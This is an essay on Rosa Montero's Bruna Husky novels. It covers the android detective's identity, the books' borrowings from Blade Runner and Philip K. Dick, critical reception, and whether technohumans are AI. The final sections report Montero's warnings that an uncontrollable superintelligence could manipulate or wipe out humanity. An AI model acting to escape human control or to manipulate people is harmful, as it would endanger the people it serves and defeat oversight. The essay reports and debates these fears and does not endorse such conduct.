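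The new body also reopens the question of what makes her Bruna. In *El peso del corazón* her body turned out to be one of twelve, so only her memories and her own few years of experience could set her apart. She has carried both into the new body, so if they made her Bruna, she has survived. She is not sure of this herself, and Cosculluela says she keeps asking whether she is real, and whether her real life is this one or the one before. Even before the fourth novel, part of her wanted continuity. In a passage Pardo-Fernández quotes from *Los tiempos del odio*, a "small android", evidently Bruna in her new body, asks a tattooist for the tattoo she had before, a line running all the way round her, over the skull, down through the left eye and leg and up the back. Pardo-Fernández compares it to a Möbius strip, a loop without an end, and sees in it her wish to go on living.

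Other people in 2111 can buy more time. *Animales difíciles* (Montero, 2025) opens with a burglar in a warehouse where hundreds of human brains float in tanks, connected to quantum computers. The law allows this only for terminal illness and similar cases, and only the rich can afford it. The burglar hangs a banner that reads "All or none", and Bruna takes the job of investigating the attack. She has just had a second life that other technohumans cannot get, so the slogan applies to her too.

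## How do Montero's androids compare with Blade Runner's replicants and with AI?

Montero's technohumans come from two earlier works. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the bounty hunter Rick Deckard hunts runaway androids on a ruined Earth where nearly all the animals have died. Ridley Scott's film version, *Blade Runner* (1982), keeps Deckard and the hunt but calls the androids "replicants", a word Dick doesn't use. The replicants' leader, Roy Batty, a combat model like Bruna, returns to Earth to get a longer life from Eldon Tyrell, the head of the company that made him, and kills Tyrell when Tyrell can't give him one. He then spares Deckard and dies on a rooftop, saying his memories will be lost "like tears in rain".

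Montero takes from these works the word "replicant", the early death, the false memories and the title of the first Bruna Husky novel, *Lágrimas en la lluvia*. She acknowledges this openly in the fiction, where *Blade Runner* is an old film and people named the androids after it. Karin Kross, who reviewed the first novel for Reactor, finds this believable because people who met humanlike androids might well name them after famous ones from the cinema. David Hebblethwaite, in Strange Horizons, says that Montero's replicants are not the film's. This is more accurate than Cuadra's claim that Montero places Bruna in the fictional universe of *Blade Runner*, since Bruna has watched the film and can hardly live in its world.

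Bruna knows Batty's last speech by heart. Morera (2022), in *Metaficcionalidad y detectives cibernéticos*, quotes her mixed opinion of the film. She thinks it gets androids wrong, and she resents how easily Batty dies. He just bows his head, like an unplugged appliance, without the torment of Total Techno Tumor (TTT). Yet she finds his words about the flimsiness of life exactly right. They remind her of her lover Merlín, whom she nursed in Scotland for the last two months of his life, and of a rainy night when he dozed beside her and time seemed to stop. Montero makes the best use of her borrowed material here, by having Bruna mourn someone she loved with a line from a film, as people often do.

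The androids in the film, Dick's novel and Montero's books die early for different reasons. In the film, as Morera explains, replicants are limited to four years as a means of control, because their makers fear they would become dangerously independent if they lived longer. Dick's androids last about as long, but only because nobody has worked out how to renew their cells. Montero is closer to Dick, since TTT begins when a technohuman's cells start dividing much too fast, and Yiannis's archive entry attributes the limit to technology. Bruna therefore has nobody to confront as Batty confronts Tyrell, the man responsible for his short life. The closest equivalent is Pablo Nopal, who chose her memories but had no say in her lifespan.

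Some of the film's replicants don't know that they are replicants. Montero's technohumans also have false memories, but they all learn from those memories what they are, so in *Lágrimas en la lluvia* an android who believes she is human is the victim of a crime.

### The android as detective

Cuadra describes Bruna as Batty and Deckard in one person, a replicant who works as a detective. The film hints that Deckard may be a replicant too, but Bruna is definitely one. Cuadra thinks Bruna identifies with Batty, the rebel, and spends her life refusing to admit that she is really Deckard, who does the humans' dirty work.

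Bruna's cases don't support this very well. Deckard's job is to kill runaway slaves. Bruna's client in the first novel is the leader of an android rights movement, and in *El peso del corazón* she works for a corrupt minister but ends up exposing the nuclear store he has been robbing. Cuadra is more convincing when he says that the film has no politicians, only corporations, replicants and police. Batty is a fugitive whose one aim is to stay alive. Bruna is a citizen with civil rights, so Montero can write about what happens to her at a border, in a hospital or in an argument about democracy. Deckard falls in love with a replicant, Rachael, and has to become an outlaw to be with her. Montero also pairs a policeman with an android woman, but she tells the story from the woman's side, and the couple don't have to flee.

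The other large change is in how androids relate to animals. Dick's bounty hunters identify androids with an empathy test. Many of the questions are about cruelty to animals, and the androids fail because they don't care. One of them, Pris, cuts the legs off a spider to see whether it can still walk. Sanz points out that in Montero's novels, the replicant is instead the one who identifies most closely with animals.

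Sanz's main evidence is Bruna's bond with Melba, the polar bear. At the end of the first novel, Bruna presses her palms against the glass of the tank and, for a moment, sees herself floating beside the bear. But the two are so alike that Bruna's sympathy is partly for herself. The bubi, a small, greedy alien animal that Bruna takes in as a pet, is a better example because it resembles her in very little. She treats it roughly at first and slowly becomes fond of it, much as she does with Gabi.

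Humans in these novels have also become kinder to animals, though too late to save most of them. Sanz notes that the law requires slaughterhouses to use anaesthetic and that anyone who wants to eat meat needs an expensive licence. In *El peso del corazón*, Bruna watches a silverback gorilla eating fruit in a virtual jungle and reflects that only a few hundred great apes survive, all on reserves. Dick's characters value living animals partly as luxury goods, and those who can't afford one settle for an electric copy. Somewhat similarly, Montero's Madrid has a cloned bear as a civic symbol.

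### Are the novels derivative?

Reviews of the first novel in English were often harsh. Hebblethwaite found its future so familiar that Montero barely needed to describe it. He admired some of the images, such as a park of artificial trees like the filter in a whale's mouth, but thought the generic material around them weakened their effect. He also complained that Bruna does little detecting and mostly goes from one informative man to the next. He thought her declaration that she is her actions and her days, not her memory, was fine but wanted Montero to take the idea further. Kross saw the book as nostalgia for 1980s science fiction and thought it had too many ideas. Both suspected that the English translation was partly to blame for the flat prose.

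M. A. Orthofer, reviewing the first novel for the Complete Review in 2012, found the science fiction solid but the mystery weak. Kross says each extract from Yiannis's archive stops the story, while Orthofer calls the extracts a clever way to supply the history without swamping the plot. Orthofer also quotes a much warmer Spanish review by Lluís Satorras, who wrote in *El País* that Montero had created a complete, dense world with an overwhelming air of reality.

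Jordi Costa reached almost the opposite conclusion from Orthofer when he reviewed *El peso del corazón* in *Babelia*, the literary supplement of *El País*, in February 2015. As Cuadra quotes him, Costa praised Montero for plunging into popular fiction without making excuses for it, but thought the book worked better as crime fiction than as science fiction. The critics were reading different novels, so both could be right. Orthofer had hoped Montero would control the sequel more firmly, and its plot does follow a clearer line, from a sick child to the source of the radiation that poisoned her.

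Cuadra doesn't think the plots improved. He says that the conspiracies are too weak to hold a reader's attention, and that Montero blames them on outsiders to protect the reputation of the United States of the Earth (EUT). He finds Labari and Cosmos absurdly small for the part, comparing their population beside the EUT's to Liechtenstein's beside China's. His criticism of the balance of power is fair, but the claim about blaming outsiders doesn't fit *El peso del corazón*, in which one of the EUT's own ministers sells the waste to Labari.

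François (2025) gives the best defence of the borrowing in *Los arquetipos femeninos en Lágrimas en la lluvia, de Rosa Montero*. She uses Jean-Louis Dufays's theory of stereotypes, which distinguishes writers who use clichés without irony, mock them, or do both at once. *Don Quixote* does both, because it is a parody of chivalric romance and also a masterpiece of the genre. François puts *Lágrimas en la lluvia* in this mixed group and argues that Montero is playing a game with readers who know the clichés. For example, Bruna goes undercover as Annie Heart, a caricature of the kind of woman she isn't, by wearing a blonde wig, padding and green contact lenses.

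François makes a good case that the clichés are deliberate, but this doesn't fully answer Hebblethwaite, since a reader can recognise that they are deliberate and still find the sentences dull. François's argument also applies much more to the first novel than to the second. The SF Encyclopedia calls the whole series an obvious homage to *Blade Runner*, but the wall against people who can't pay for clean air and the secret waste store at Onkalo take very little from the film.

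Montero defends her approach by saying that she isn't trying to predict the future. She told Martín Rodrigo that science fiction is a wonderful tool for talking about the here and now, and in January 2025 she told Laura Garcia Higueras (2025), of the Spanish news site elDiario.es, that the Bruna books are the most realistic she has written. She refuses to call their world a dystopia because she thinks it is like ours and no worse. This is a reasonable answer to Costa's complaint that Bruna has the politics of the last century, but it also means that readers who want strange new minds from science fiction will find few here.

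### Are technohumans a kind of AI?

Technohumans are artificial and intelligent, but they are living bodies rather than computer programs, so they aren't artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Bruna spent fourteen months in gestation. She drinks too much white wine, has hangovers, gets an infection from a child's bite and will die of cancer. Kross nevertheless calls beings of this kind "human-form AIs", and Morera also speaks of artificial intelligences when he discusses them.

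A technohuman resembles a computer only in her memory, which other people can write, tamper with and even move to a new body. Montero draws much of her plot from this.

The novels have actual machines too, but Montero shows little interest in their inner lives. In *El peso del corazón*, Bruna has to deal with a talking machine at the border that is merely stupid. The first chapter of *Animales difíciles* mentions loading robots that stand idle in a warehouse and "romigos", friendly robots covered in silicone that is pleasant to touch. The burglar who walks past the loading robots doesn't wonder what they feel.

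By contrast, readers of these novels can't doubt that Bruna has feelings. François notes that Montero tells almost all of the first novel from Bruna's point of view, so readers know her thoughts from the start. Other characters can easily recognize her as an android by her vertical pupils, so Montero doesn't need a test like the one in Dick's novel and Scott's film, where much of the suspense comes from wondering whether the test works.

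Pardo-Fernández argues that *Lágrimas en la lluvia* and *Blade Runner* both criticise people who treat anyone different as a threat. Montero can take that criticism further because she has already established that her androids have minds, so she can ask what humans owe to people they have manufactured. With a computer program that talks, we would first have to find out whether it has a mind. A reader could finish all four novels convinced that technohumans deserve equal rights and still be no better at judging whether a program has a mind.

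At the start of *Animales difíciles*, Montero makes it clear that even brains in tanks, which have no faces or voices, can suffer. A burglar's device drains the tanks, and he hears a piercing shriek, which the narrator calls the brains' cry of agony. The burglar also dies within a minute and a half.

### Montero's warnings about AI

AI becomes a main subject only in this fourth novel. One of its two epigraphs, quoted in Marta Marne's review, is from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI: "Creating something smarter than you is a basic evolutionary error." On the cover, the publisher says that people are recklessly developing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without knowing whether they will be able to control it. A notice on the copyright page prohibits using the book to train AI.

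When the novel came out, Montero explained her fears about AI to Garcia Higueras, though she granted that it does a lot of good, for instance in medicine. She expects it to destroy jobs but considers this the least of its dangers, because new jobs appeared after earlier technological revolutions. She worries much more about manipulation. She cited a study which found that people had begun to use words typical of ChatGPT in speech, and took this as a sign that AI was already shaping their thoughts. She also supports the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who wants human rights law to protect the mind from interference.

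Montero's greatest fear about AI is human extinction. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, for the view that a superior intelligence could end humanity, and she predicted that one would arrive within fifty years. She compares people facing a superintelligence to ants, which don't understand what a human being is and can't make anyone respect an anthill. She doesn't imagine an evil genius from a film. She thinks greed and scientific excitement keep developers from considering the consequences.

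Montero repeated this warning in July 2025 at the Semana Negra, a crime-writing festival in Gijón, where she said that AI could wipe out humanity, the Catalan newspaper *Ara* reported. By September 2026 she sounded more urgent. Less than two years earlier she had placed the danger some time in the next half-century, but now she told the Uruguayan newspaper *Primera Hora* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just announced that a superintelligence was close, and that if he succeeded it could end humanity at any moment.

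In that interview she also said that AI will upset the work of writers, but her fear is that people are losing control over their lives. She accused five technology companies of taking over the communications, defence, health, education and transport of Western governments. This is close to the world of her novels, where companies once owned the air. It is a different danger from a machine that nobody controls, though Montero tends to treat them as one. If five companies hold all the power, laws or voters might still take it from them, but neither would help much against a superintelligence that regards people as ants.

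In November 2026, Montero told Infobae that *Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000 years and has put itself at risk of extinction three times in the last eighty, with atomic bombs, global warming and AI. *El peso del corazón* deals with the first two through its stolen nuclear waste and drowned coasts, and *Animales difíciles* adds AI. She also said that she still believes in people's ability to recover when everything seems lost.

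### Sympathy for androids, fear of AI

A human supremacist in Bruna's Madrid would welcome Bostrom's line that it is an error to create something smarter than oneself, since androids are cleverer than the average human and have already rebelled once. The reviewer in Turia writes that by *Animales difíciles* all the power Bruna used to have in her body is in her head, so by Bostrom's line it was an error to create her. The burglar in the same novel sees a combat rep on guard and thinks of her as one of the monsters who take jobs from humans. Montero gives this bigot a complaint very similar to one she makes about AI herself, though she considers it a minor one.

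Still, Montero can sympathise with androids and fear AI without contradicting herself, because in both cases she sides with whoever is weaker. Technohumans die young and have little power, whereas the superintelligence she fears would have more power than everybody else put together. The manipulation she worries about also resembles the doctoring of technohumans' memories in *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, and she now sees people in general as vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

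Montero could also say that it is wrong to create artificial minds but that people owe them fair treatment once they exist. That position is consistent but uncomfortable for her, because it resembles the view of the humans in her books who want to close the production plants on moral grounds.

The comparison with ants recalls Dick's androids, which are frightening because they are clever and don't care about weaker creatures, as Pris shows with the spider. Montero gave her own androids sympathy for animals, but she now expects AI to have something like the coldness of Dick's. She expects this because of the difference in intelligence, but Bruna doesn't fit that reasoning. In *El peso del corazón* she is stronger, faster and sharper than most of the people around her, yet she risks her life for a sick child who bites. Montero could answer that Bruna remembers growing up human, if only through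 Nopal's memories, and that a superintelligence might have nothing similar to make it care.
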